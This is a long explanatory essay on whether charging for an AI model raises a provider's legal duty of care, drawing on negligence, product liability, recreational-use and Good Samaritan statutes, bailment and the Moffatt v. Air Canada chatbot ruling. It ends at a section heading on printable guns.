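# Does charging for access to an AI model create a heightened duty of care?

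## What is being asked, and what counts as charging?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. Some AI chatbots require a monthly fee, others are free, and some developers publish a whole model for anyone to download and run. The question is whether a provider who charges owes more care than one who does not, whether to users or to anyone else the model might harm.

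There is some reason to suspect that charging for access to an AI model creates a heightened duty of care. A shop that sells a ladder makes legal promises about it that a neighbour who lends one does not, and most people expect more from something they have paid for. But "heightened" has more than one legal meaning, and it is unclear whether "charging" includes earning money from users who never pay the company anything.

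### The legal terms

The question falls mostly under tort law, the rules that let an injured person claim compensation for someone else's wrongful conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law is largely state law that judges developed case by case, so an answer in California may not hold in Texas.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take the care they owed. Suppose a driver reads a text message at the wheel and hits a cyclist. The driver owed the cyclist a duty of care, as drivers do to everyone else on the road. The standard of care is how much care the duty requires, which for a driver is the care a reasonable motorist would take. Some rules set a much lower standard and require a person only to avoid gross negligence, which is a failure to take even slight care, such as leaving a loaded gun on a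 playground bench. Breach is conduct that falls below the standard, such as reading the text while driving. Causation is the link between the breach and the injury. If the cyclist swerved so late that no driver could have stopped, reading the text did not cause the collision. The injury must also be one that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

Common practice does not settle what counts as reasonable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 US case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank, so the owner was in breach. An AI developer therefore cannot rely on the defence that its rivals are equally careless.

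Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour must pay, however good the cage was. A more common form is strict product liability, which makes a business that sells a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, such as an electric shock from a new kettle.

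A warranty is a promise about quality, and it belongs to contract law. Some warranties are implied, meaning the law adds them to a sale even if no one states them. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-314*, that state's version of a rule found across the United States, a merchant who sells goods promises that they are fit for their ordinary purposes, unless the contract validly excludes the promise. For example, a shop that sells a leaky umbrella breaches this implied warranty.

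The meaning of "duty of care" varies by jurisdiction. Kierans and colleagues point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, abandoned in early 2025, that defined it as "a required standard of conduct". This definition combines whether a duty exists with how much care it requires. American lawyers treat these as separate questions, and the distinction matters a good deal when a provider charges for access.

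Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, says that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The duty behind it has no obvious connection with payment. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this general duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that a contract can sometimes limit the duty but does not create it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The owners of the ruined machines may have a claim even though they were never customers of the company.

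### Three meanings of "heightened"

A heightened duty of care can include a new duty where none existed before. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property broadly, but their finances and feelings only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer, and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to them in a highly sexualised way. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer owes no duty of care in either case under existing doctrine. If courts began to let subscribers sue over such harms but still refused free users, the fee would have created a duty. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty that doesn't depend on price, requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did the same.

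"Heightened" can also refer to a stricter standard of care under a duty that everyone agrees exists. Doctors are the usual example, because they must show the skill and prudence of their profession and not just the care of a sensible layperson. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, applies the same idea to developers. It relies on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, for the principle that people with superior skill must take care that matches their skill. Under that principle, expertise raises the standard. A company's engineers know as much about the risks of their model when they offer it free as when they sell it, so on this reasoning the higher standard protects free users too.

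The boldest version is liability without fault, where the provider pays even if it was careful. Strict product liability is the obvious candidate, but according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has drifted towards negligence for complaints about a product's design or warnings. The injured person must then show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that an adequate warning was missing. Liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the rest, like a bottle with a hairline crack. Ramakrishnan thinks it is probably wrong to class even the egregious flaws of a general-purpose model as manufacturing defects. That seems right to the extent that every user gets the same model, flaws included. All this assumes that a court would treat a model as a product and not as a service, which is unsettled.

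Whether payment matters depends on which meaning of "duty of care" is intended, so the report's question has no single yes-or-no answer. An implied warranty arises from a contract of sale, so the price is part of the rule. The general duty in negligence protects strangers who have paid nothing. Product liability falls between the two. The seller must be in the business of selling, but the liability described in the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) covers injury to third parties as well as to buyers.

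### Ways of paying for a model

In everyday speech, a company charges when the user pays money. Contract lawyers use a wider concept, consideration, which is something of value, usually but not always money, that one side gives in return for a promise or permission. Monetisation is wider still and covers earning from a model by any route, including fees, advertising and personal data. It has its own consequences under EU law.

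Who pays for a model is also separate from who runs it. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. With an open-weight model, users download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and can run it anywhere.

| Form of access | Who pays | Who controls the running model | Can the provider correct it later? | Examples |
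|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | Usually nobody pays the developer; whoever runs the model pays for the computers | Whoever downloads it | No; a better version may follow, but old copies stay in use | Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's open models |
| Free app | Nobody; the provider bears the cost | The provider | Yes | Claude's free plan |
| App funded by advertising or data | Advertisers | The provider | Yes | ChatGPT Free, where advertising is available |
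| Subscription | The user, by the month | The provider | Yes | ChatGPT Plus and Pro |
| Pay-per-use API | A software developer, by volume | The provider runs the model; the software developer controls the product built on it | Yes for the model, no for the product built on it | OpenAI's API |
| Enterprise contract | An organisation | Usually the provider, with some settings in the customer's hands | Usually, within the terms of the contract | ChatGPT Enterprise |

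Two of the rows cover access that is free to the user, but they otherwise have little in common. The provider of a free app can quickly fix a dangerous fault for every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot once people have copies. This kind of control already matters in some areas of tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession. If free apps and free downloads end up under different duties, the reason may well be control rather than price.

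The advertising row describes a recent practice, but a leading chatbot already shows advertisements to people who pay nothing, on a very large scale. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which lists advertising, subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs as parts of one business model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users and advertising in 89 countries; The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83.

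Free users supply something in return, though not money. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes how a question about mattresses can bring up an ad next to the answer, based on the question, the user's rough location and the device. If personalisation is on, past chats can also influence which ad appears. OpenAI promises in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, not to share conversations with advertisers, who see only aggregate figures such as views and clicks.

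The same help page shows how poorly the words "free" and "paid" describe OpenAI's plans. OpenAI puts advertisements on its free plan and also on Go, which cost $8 a month in the United States in February 2026, according to Pitch's *ChatGPT rolls out ad testing for US Free and Go plan users*. A Go subscriber therefore both pays and sees advertisements. A free user can turn advertisements off in the settings, and so use ChatGPT without paying or seeing them, but gets fewer messages a day and loses some tools, such as image generation.

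A payment-based rule would impose a stronger duty only on providers who charge. If charging means taking money from the user, the rule protects the Go subscriber but neither kind of free user. If it means monetisation, the rule also protects the free user who sees advertisements, but that user could lose the protection by changing a setting, even while talking to the same chatbot about the same things.

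Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertisements, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads* (2026) reported, and paid for a Super Bowl commercial to publicize the promise.

### Safety training, and why users share it

Safety training makes a model less likely to produce harmful outputs. It follows pre-training, in which developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights until the predictions are good. Pre-training gives the model knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to avoid helping with a poison or encouraging a suicidal person. In safety training, human raters or other models score sample answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Answers score well if they, for example, refuse to help with a weapon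 or steer someone in crisis towards help. The effect is spread through the weights rather than stored in a separate list of rules that a provider could switch on for one customer and off for another.

Paying and non-paying users usually share a model, largely because training is very expensive and happens once per model, while another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. A company therefore has little reason to train a second, less careful version for people who do not pay. Instead, it charges for more messages, extra tools, no advertisements, and sometimes a larger model. When subscribers and free users get different models, each model's safety training still applies to everyone who uses it. Providers can more easily vary the safeguards around a hosted model, such as filters on its answers or checks on a user's age. Open weights also come with safety training, but anyone who downloads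 them can train it away.

Safety training is also relevant to breach. *Operational Agency* treats the robustness of a model's safeguards and the developer's choice of training constraints as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care. A subscriber and a free user who suffered the same injury from the same model would rely on much the same evidence.

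## When does negligence law ask whether money changed hands?

A duty of care in negligence usually doesn't depend on payment. Someone who supplies a drink, a service or advice must normally take reasonable care over it, even if the person who gets hurt paid nothing. Legislatures and judges have made exceptions for some things provided free, each for its own reason. Those reasons matter for AI models because some exceptions were made for unrelated purposes, such as keeping farmland open to hikers.

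### Care that nobody paid for

In August 1928, May Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a Scottish café. She alleged that a decomposed snail in the bottle gave her shock and severe gastroenteritis. According to a 2010 lecture from the law-reporting body ICLR, her main problem was that she had no contract, because her friend had dealt with the café owner. Donoghue sued the manufacturer instead.

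In *M'Alister (or Donoghue) v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who drank from a bottle she had not bought. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take care not to injure their neighbours, meaning "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind. Payment plays no part in that test. Atkin noted that a drinker who was not the buyer had no contract or warranty to rely on, and thought it would be a grave defect in the law to leave her without a remedy.

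Someone had still paid for the ginger beer. Atkin's rule covers a manufacturer who sells goods, so the duty doesn't depend on whether the injured person paid, but the rule doesn't quite reach a product that nobody buys. A chatbot funded by advertisers is fairly similar to the ginger beer, because the provider gets its money from someone other than the user. Open weights that no one pays for are less similar.

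Atkin also limited the rule to goods that reach the consumer as they left the maker, "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A free app fits that condition because its answers go straight from the provider's computers to the user. A company that downloads a model, retrains it and builds a product on it has had plenty of opportunity to examine it. That might weaken the original developer's duty to the company's users, although some faults are too rare for reasonable testing to find.

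US law deals more directly with services that nobody pays for. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from the 1960s, covers anyone who undertakes, "gratuitously or for consideration", a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. They are liable for physical harm if they perform the service carelessly and either increase the danger or cause harm because the other person relied on them. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores* (2003), the Kansas Supreme Court traced the section to the principle that a duty of care does not require payment. The principle is much older than the Restatement. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals applied it in 1958, quoting an earlier New York opinion that called it "ancient learning".

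The Kansas judges described an earlier case that illustrates the rule. International Harvester, which made engines for irrigation, approached farmers about monitoring the oil they used. The company took samples and told the farmers that their oil was "OK", so they kept using it all season. The analysis was wrong, and the engines suffered $160,000 in damage. A jury found for the farmers and the court upheld the verdict. International Harvester had no obligation to test anyone's oil, but once it did so and the farmers relied on the result, it had to use reasonable care.

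In the ice cream case itself, however, the women lost even though they were customers of the business. Staff at a Braum's shop knew of a tornado warning but told customers only that a storm was coming, and insisted that they leave. As two of the women drove home, the tornado threw a truck into their car. The shop's emergency plan let customers shelter in a refrigerated room if someone sighted a tornado or the sirens sounded. The court held that the plan was not a promise to protect customers from a tornado that no one had seen at the shop. The women had not relied on the plan either.

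Section 323 would treat an AI provider's subscribers and free users alike. If a provider tells people that its chatbot will recognise a suicidal crisis and direct them to help, it has arguably undertaken a protective service, and a free user who relied on that assurance could invoke the section. An internal safety policy that users have never seen is more like the plan for the refrigerated room. The developer of a freely downloadable model is less likely to have undertaken anything, because it provides no continuing service once people have the weights, though it may have made promises about the model beforehand.

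The section covers only physical harm, and only services that protect someone, so it has little to do with a chatbot that writes a bad cover letter. A companion rule, section 324A, covers harm to third persons. The Kansas Court of Appeals quotes that rule in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, and it contains the same phrase, "gratuitously or for consideration".

### Land that is free to enter

The clearest American example of a duty that depends on a charge comes from recreational use statutes, which most states have. Under these statutes, a landowner who lets the public use land free of charge for recreation such as hiking, camping or fishing generally owes no duty to make it safe or to warn of dangers (Kozlowski, 2016, *Recreational Use Statutes in State Supreme Courts*). The owner loses this protection by charging a fee, and even without a fee is still liable for willful or wanton misconduct,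 which is close to intending the injury.

The California Court of Appeal's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Superior Court* (2017) shows how much can depend on the fee. In July 2012, twelve-year-old Zachary Rowe went camping with his family in a San Mateo County park. His mother paid the county $50 for five nights. A 75-foot tree fell on the tent where Zachary was sleeping and caused catastrophic injuries. The tree stood 30 to 40 feet from a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which had a right to enter the park to inspect the line and manage the vegetation around it. Zachary sued PG&E, alleging that it had carelessly inspected and maintained the trees.

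PG&E replied that it owed him no duty of care. California's statute protects anyone with an interest in the land, and both sides accepted that the utility's right of access was such an interest. But the protection does not apply where permission to enter "was granted for a consideration". The family had paid $50, but none of it went to PG&E. The county did pay PG&E for the park's electricity, and the court left open whether that mattered. PG&E argued that a defendant loses the protection only if it receives some of the visitor's payment.

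The court disagreed, beginning with the text. The statute preserves liability "in any case" where someone paid for permission to enter, without specifying who must receive the payment. The legislature made an exception for payments by the state, so it could also have limited who receives the payment, but it did not.

The court then described the purpose of the immunity as a bargain in which the public gets free access to private land and the owners get protection from negligence claims. It called PG&E's position "a quo with no quid" because once visitors have to pay, the public no longer gets its half of the bargain, and there is no reason to keep protecting anyone with an interest in the land.

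The court also worried that PG&E's reading would let utilities be careless with power lines at ski resorts and amusement parks, and let food sellers leave broken glass on the ground, while only the landowner faced claims from paying visitors. A visitor does not care how the businesses on a site divide the entrance fee. The judges thought that people who pay to enter can expect not to be left responsible for their own safety.

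PG&E's strongest objection was that it had no control over the charge, so the county could remove its protection by setting a fee. The court accepted that this might be so, but regarded it as a consequence of the landowner's greater rights. PG&E also predicted that owners would close their land to avoid exposing one another to claims, but it offered no real example. The judges thought an owner who charges would prefer to share the risk with a utility that may have created the hazard.

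The family won only a ruling that the statute did not block the claim. The court did not decide whether PG&E had been negligent, or even whether it would owe Zachary a duty under ordinary law. Payment removed a protection that would have left PG&E liable only for willful or malicious conduct, but it did not raise the standard of care above the ordinary one. A campsite fee heightens the duty only by comparison with the very low duty the legislature set for free land.

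Other states take a much narrower view of what counts as a charge. In *Garreans by Garreans v. City of Omaha* (1984), a couple paid $10.50 to use a camper pad in a city park for three days. Two of their grandsons, both twelve, came to visit and dropped a lit firecracker into a drum marked as flammable, which exploded and burned them. The trial judge awarded the boys nearly $348,000, but the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed.

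The majority held that a charge means money paid for the right to enter. Anyone could walk into the park for free, and the fee bought only the use of a pad with electricity. The judges relied partly on a Georgia ruling that a parking fee was not an entrance charge, because people on foot did not pay. They added that the boys' grandmother, not the boys, had paid, and that the boys' carelessness would have defeated their claim anyway.

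Justice Shanahan's dissent objected to the point about the grandmother, arguing that making the boys' claim depend on who paid brought back the old requirement of a contract between the injured person and the wrongdoer. US courts had been abandoning that requirement since a 1916 New York case about a defective Buick, which Lord Atkin had praised in Donoghue's case. The objection is persuasive as a matter of ordinary negligence, but the majority was interpreting a statute that made payment relevant.

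Recreation Law's *Fees are charged, recreation is happening, but can the recreational use act* (2015) points out that landowners can open their land for free and still recover some costs by charging for extras. Maine's highest court reached a similar result in 1989, in an opinion by Justice Collins. George Robbins paid the Great Northern Paper Company $95 a year to lease a lot by a pond. He drowned while driving to his camp there, on a company road that had flooded because the gates of the company's dam were open. The court held that the rent paid for the lot, and that the public could use the company's other land and roads for free. Collins read the statute's protection broadly and its exception for payment narrowly, which the California judges refused to do.

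The Nebraska Supreme Court later cut back the protection for a different reason in *Bronsen v. Dawes County* (2006), where a woman had broken her ankle in a hole on a courthouse lawn. The court held that the statute had never covered government bodies, because providing parks is part of their job and they need no incentive to do it. Within a month, Claims Journal's *More Fallout Expected from Neb. Supreme Court Ruling on Liability* (2006) described skate parks in three Nebraska cities as the ruling's first casualties. That is slim evidence, but it suggests that liability can affect even a city's willingness to offer something free.

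If a legislature passed a similar statute for AI models, developers would owe no duty of care to people who used the models for free. A Nebraska or Maine judge might treat a ChatGPT Plus subscription like a camper pad fee, because it buys extras on top of a free service, and the subscriber would then have no better claim than a free user. Under the California reading, if a start-up built a tutoring app on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 and charged $10 a month for it, Meta could lose its protection against the app's users even though it received none of the money.

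It is less clear whether advertising counts as payment. The California judges relied on a 1983 federal ruling about three people who died in a flash flood while visiting a national recreation area. Entry was free, but the victims had paid a private company for rentals and other amenities, and the government took a fixed share of the company's revenue. The federal court counted this as payment. It treated the exception for charges as a way to identify an owner "whose land is open for business reasons". An app funded by advertising would probably be treated as open for business reasons too. A developer that publishes weights and hopes to gain a reputation or future customers might not be, because California courts have refused to count a remote and merely potential benefit.

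This exercise does not describe existing law. Legislatures chose to protect landowners through these statutes, and a developer that gives away a model cannot claim a landowner's immunity. Without a statute of its own, the developer starts from the general duty in negligence.

The comparison with land is also weak. Kozlowski describes an Ohio case in which a park employee's mower threw a rock into a visitor's face. The state's Supreme Court held that the recreational use statute did not apply, because the injury came from the employee's conduct and not from the condition of the park. Harm from a chatbot's dangerous instructions is more like harm from an employee's conduct than harm from the condition of land.

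### Rescuers, food donors and passengers

Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency. California's law covers people who give emergency care at the scene, in good faith and without compensation, though bystanders without medical training are still liable for gross negligence. The legislature did not want fear of a lawsuit to stop people from helping, and the compensation condition limits the protection to volunteers.

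The law excuses a volunteer rescuer's mistakes largely because the rescuer had no time to prepare. The provider of a free chatbot that explains how to stop heavy bleeding may resemble a volunteer, but it is not at the scene and had months to test the product before the emergency. The developer of a free downloadable model is even further from the scene and may not know that anyone is using the model for first aid.

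Food donation is a better comparison for open weights. Under the federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, someone who in good faith gives apparently wholesome food to a charity for people in need is liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Congress wanted shops and restaurants to give away surplus food instead of throwing it out. Under a change that became law in January 2023, charities can charge up to the cost of handling and distributing the food without losing the protection, so even this statute about gifts does not require a price of zero.

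Like a food donor, the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives away something that others pass on. But the Act covers food and groceries, and Congress has not extended it to software. The Act also protects donors from strict liability, which raises the separate question of whether strict liability can apply to free products at all.

Automobile guest statutes came closest to applying a payment-based rule to everyday life. From the 1920s, many states barred passengers who had not paid for a ride from suing the driver for ordinary negligence. In California, a guest could recover only if the driver was drunk or committed willful misconduct. If two passengers suffered the same injuries in a crash and only one had contributed to the cost of the trip, only that passenger could sue for ordinary negligence.

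Supporters of these laws thought it ungrateful to sue a generous driver and feared that friends would collude to defraud the driver's insurer. The California Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Brown v. Merlo* (1973) and struck the statute down as a denial of equal protection. The judges pointed out that hosts already owed reasonable care to social guests in their homes. Most drivers had insurance by then, so they seldom had to pay claims themselves. The court also objected that the statute barred every honest passenger from suing in order to stop a few dishonest ones.

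Most states with a guest statute have since repealed it or seen their courts strike it down, though Alabama still has one. The US Supreme Court upheld Connecticut's in 1929, so *Brown v. Merlo* does not show that the Constitution forbids every distinction between paying and non-paying users. Its reasoning carries over to a free app, because a subscriber and a free user of the same model are in much the same position as the paying and non-paying passengers, and a large AI company hardly needs protection from ungrateful free users. The comparison doesn't hold for a free download, where the person who runs the model is closer to a driver than to a passenger.

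### Looking after other people's property

A bailment is an arrangement in which one person holds another's goods, as a cloakroom holds a coat. In the English case of *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), a man who had charge of someone else's brandy broke the cask and spilt it. He was liable even though he had not been paid. Gould, one of the judges, said the man was liable because the owner had trusted him.

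When one person holds another's goods, payment has affected how much care the holder owes, because lawyers traditionally graded the standard by who benefited. Someone who looked after goods as a favour owed slight care, someone paid to do it owed ordinary care, and someone who borrowed goods free for their own use owed great care. Schouler's *Law of Bailments* (1905), an American treatise, arranges the subject along these lines. Many courts now ask what care was reasonable in the circumstances, including whether the holder was paid.

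The nearest parallel in AI is a free app that stores a user's documents or past conversations. On the old scale, the provider might owe free users only slight care, and paying users more. But bailment law developed around physical goods, and whether it covers data is unsettled. A provider that uses the conversations to choose advertisements also benefits from them, so it could not easily claim to be storing them as a favour. And bailment would not help a user harmed by the chatbot's advice, because that harm does not involve property left in the provider's care.

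A person who downloads a model leaves nothing with the developer, so the closer comparison is with someone who lends or gives away a ladder. Under the traditional rule, lenders and donors owed less than sellers did. They had to warn about dangers they knew of or had reason to know of, but did not have to inspect the ladder for hidden faults. If a court applied that rule to open weights, the developer's own safety tests would be important evidence of what it knew. This would give developers a reason to test less, because one that had tested thoroughly would have more to disclose than one that had barely tested. A court also probably would not treat a large company's public release of a model like a favour between neighbours.

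### Free advice from someone with something to sell

A speaker's financial interest matters in negligence law when careless information causes a purely financial loss. An appeal ruling from the Tennessee Courts sets out Section 552 of the Restatement, which covers false information that someone supplies in the course of business, or in another transaction "in which he has a pecuniary interest". The speaker is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care and the listener justifiably relied on the information in a business transaction. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (1978) quotes the official commentary, which restricts the rule to speakers with a pecuniary interest.

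Information is easy to repeat, and one wrong remark can cost a great many people money. Requiring the speaker to have a financial interest protects people who were only trying to help from liability. But the listener need not have paid for the information itself. According to the commentary, as quoted by the Louisiana Court of Appeal (1981), the speaker normally stands to be paid for the information or for a transaction of which it is part. An estate agent who gives a buyer the wrong boundary doesn't charge for the answer but hopes to earn a commission on the sale. The commentary contrasts advice given in the course of business with a lawyer's offhand opinion to a friend in the street. The friend can expect honesty but not professional care.

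The Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Moffatt bought flights and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy.

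The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of "their commercial relationship as a service provider and consumer". Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

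Moffatt paid nothing to use the chatbot, but Air Canada had an obvious financial interest in selling fares. The decision therefore supports a duty of care for free chatbots that help a business sell something else. It carries little weight as a precedent, though, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it tried to rely on. In a 2024 message to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar disputes.

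It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to a general-purpose app. Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks the free version of ChatGPT about a tax deadline, gets the wrong date and has to pay a penalty. OpenAI gave the answer in the course of its business, and may have earned money from an advertisement beside it, so the lack of a subscription probably would not defeat a claim under section 552. The owner would have more trouble showing justifiable reliance on a chatbot that warns users it can make mistakes. Unlike Air Canada, which was the authority on its own refund policy, OpenAI is not the authority on tax. A parent who asked about school fees would have a further problem, because section 552 concerns business transactions.

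The speaker's financial interest matters much less when a wrong answer causes physical injury. A separate section of the Restatement, 311, covers careless false information that causes physical harm, and it does not require the speaker to have a financial interest. A free user injured by mixing two cleaning products on a chatbot's advice could therefore rely on the same rule as a subscriber, if a court treated the chatbot's answer as information from the provider.

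When a model is free to download, the person who relies on its answers usually gets them from the business that runs it, not from the developer. If an airline downloaded an open-weight model and used it to answer questions about refunds, it would be in Air Canada's position, and having got the model for free would be no defence.

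## Can something given away free carry strict product liability?

Strict product liability in the United States began as a rule about sales, so a supplier that gives a product away can argue that it sold nothing. Courts have mostly rejected that defence when the supplier was a business that hoped to profit in some other way. They have said less about suppliers with no such hope, and some developers of open-weight models would put themselves in that group.

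### From "sells" to "otherwise distributes"

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the older wording in 1965 as section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts. The section covers "one who sells any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, if the seller is in the business of selling such products. The injured person need not have bought the product, but the text seems to require that somebody did.

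According to Cantú (1988), in *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, early decisions insisted on a sale, but courts soon relaxed that requirement. In 1965 New Jersey's highest court applied strict liability to a company that rented out trucks, reasoning that a rental business puts vehicles on the market much as a manufacturer does. Other courts extended strict liability to demonstration machines and free samples. By 1988, "one who sells" had come to mean one who puts a product into the stream of commerce by any means.

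The third Restatement's volume on products liability, from 1998, put the change into the text. Section 1 applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Section 20, which Steenson (1998) sets out in full in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, defines the added words. A supplier "otherwise distributes" a product by providing it to someone "in a commercial transaction other than a sale". Examples include businesses that lease or lend products, or provide them to promote their use "or some other commercial activity". The user doesn't have to pay, but the transaction has to be commercial.

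Steenson reports that the official comments on section 20 cover products given away in a sales promotion and products that a company lends free as an integral part of its marketing. They exclude a grocer's shopping carts, which the shop lends free as a convenience. The Texas products liability statute defines a seller as someone in the business of placing a product in the stream of commerce "for any commercial purpose", and does not mention price.

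### Hair lotion, a forklift and a free drink

In February 1965 a salesman gave Ellen McKisson, who owned a beauty shop in Amarillo, a free sample of a permanent-wave lotion. One of her employees used it on her in April. The hair on the crown of her head fell out, the lotion burned her scalp and face, and by morning her eyes had swollen shut. A chemical engineer testified that the lotion had probably separated in its container, leaving one part strong enough to work as a hair remover.

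The jury put the damages at $1,000 and found that the salon had been careless, because a prudent beautician would have known not to use the lotion on bleached hair. The judges assumed that this finding would defeat a negligence claim, but a user's failure to discover a defect is no defence to strict liability. McKisson's family could therefore win only if the sample counted as a sale. The Supreme Court of Texas held in *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates, Inc* (1967) that it did, since a company that hands out advertising samples in the expectation of future sales is "in the same position as one who sells the product".

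Three years earlier, in *Delaney v. Towmotor Corporation* (1964), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had applied strict liability to a free loan. Towmotor, which made forklifts, had lent a new model to a firm of dockworkers in New York to try out. Seven weeks later the machine's overhead guard collapsed and injured the driver, William Delaney. Towmotor argued that, like someone who lends equipment to a friend, it had to warn only of the defects it knew about. The court disagreed. Judge Friendly, working from a draft of section 402A, thought that "sells" described the most common situation and did not limit the rule to sales. He could see no sensible reason why Delaney should have fewer rights than if Towmotor had sold the machine for a nominal deposit and a right to return it.

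Here too, strict liability decided the case, because the jury had cleared Towmotor of negligent design. Friendly was predicting how New York's courts would rule, and he left open whether a mere dealer that lent a forklift for free would be liable. New York courts now accept that strict liability can arise from a loan. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) reports a ruling reviving a claim against a company that may have owned and lent out the machine that injured someone.

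In *Levondosky v. Marina Associates* (1990), a federal district judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss a strict liability claim by Robert Levondosky, whom a casino had given a free drink in a defective glass. Mannion (2019), in *Showdown at High Noon*, quotes the judge's reasoning that the casino knew how old the glass was and how its staff had washed and stored it. That reasoning has more to do with control over the glass than with money, although a casino hopes to earn something from a customer it gives a free drink.

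Judges have also given a reason that does concern money. Cantú quotes a 1978 Alabama decision, which reasoned that with a demonstration, a lease or a free sample, just as with a sale, "the profit motive of the manufacturer is apparent". Mannion summarises a traditional economic defence of strict liability, which is that a manufacturer can build the cost of injuries into its prices and so spread it among all its customers. A free sample has no price, but the people who later buy the lotion can bear the cost. A supplier with no paying customers has nobody to spread the cost among.

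### Free products that fall outside the rule

In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham*, the Supreme Court of Texas held in 2004 that strict liability did not apply to a trailer FFE had provided without charge to Larry Fulgham, a trucker who hauled its freight. The trailer had broken loose in March 1998, and his truck overturned. FFE did not sell or lease trailers, and it had lent this one only to get its own work done. The judges relied on a 1978 case in which a tyre blew out and killed a man who was testing tyres for their manufacturer. The manufacturer had sold thousands of identical tyres, but it had never released that one to an ordinary consumer.

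By that reasoning, a contractor whom an AI company hires to probe an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour is in the test driver's position. Someone who uses a free "beta" version of a chatbot is not, because the company has released the model to the public, even though it may well learn from that person's conversations.

Experimental products are sometimes another exception. In 1970 Katherine Gaston was injected with chymopapain, an unapproved drug, for a damaged disc in her back, and was left with constant pain and an abnormal gait. The manufacturer argued that it had not sold the drug because it had supplied it without charge. In *Gaston v. Hunter* (1978), the Arizona Court of Appeals declined to read "seller" so strictly, but said that it would be "improvident" to impose strict liability on the maker of an investigational drug unless the facts were unusual. The court stressed that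 the patient must be able to make an informed choice. Gaston had signed a form explaining that the drug was investigational.

### Neighbours and hobbyists

Charging a price isn't enough to bring someone within the rule. An official comment on section 1, which Mannion quotes, excludes noncommercial sellers, such as a person who sells food to a neighbour or a private owner who sells a car. The car's buyer, even one who paid thousands of dollars, would have to prove negligence, while Ellen McKisson could rely on strict liability for a lotion she got for free.

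Courts decide whether someone is in the business of selling by looking at how the transaction relates to the defendant's usual work and how many similar transactions there have been. Advertising and formal contracts also suggest a business. Mannion discusses legal scholar Nora Engstrom's example of a "3-D hobbyist" who prints a household object for a friend. If the object breaks and injures the friend, the hobbyist is usually only an occasional seller and is not strictly liable.

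### The printable gun

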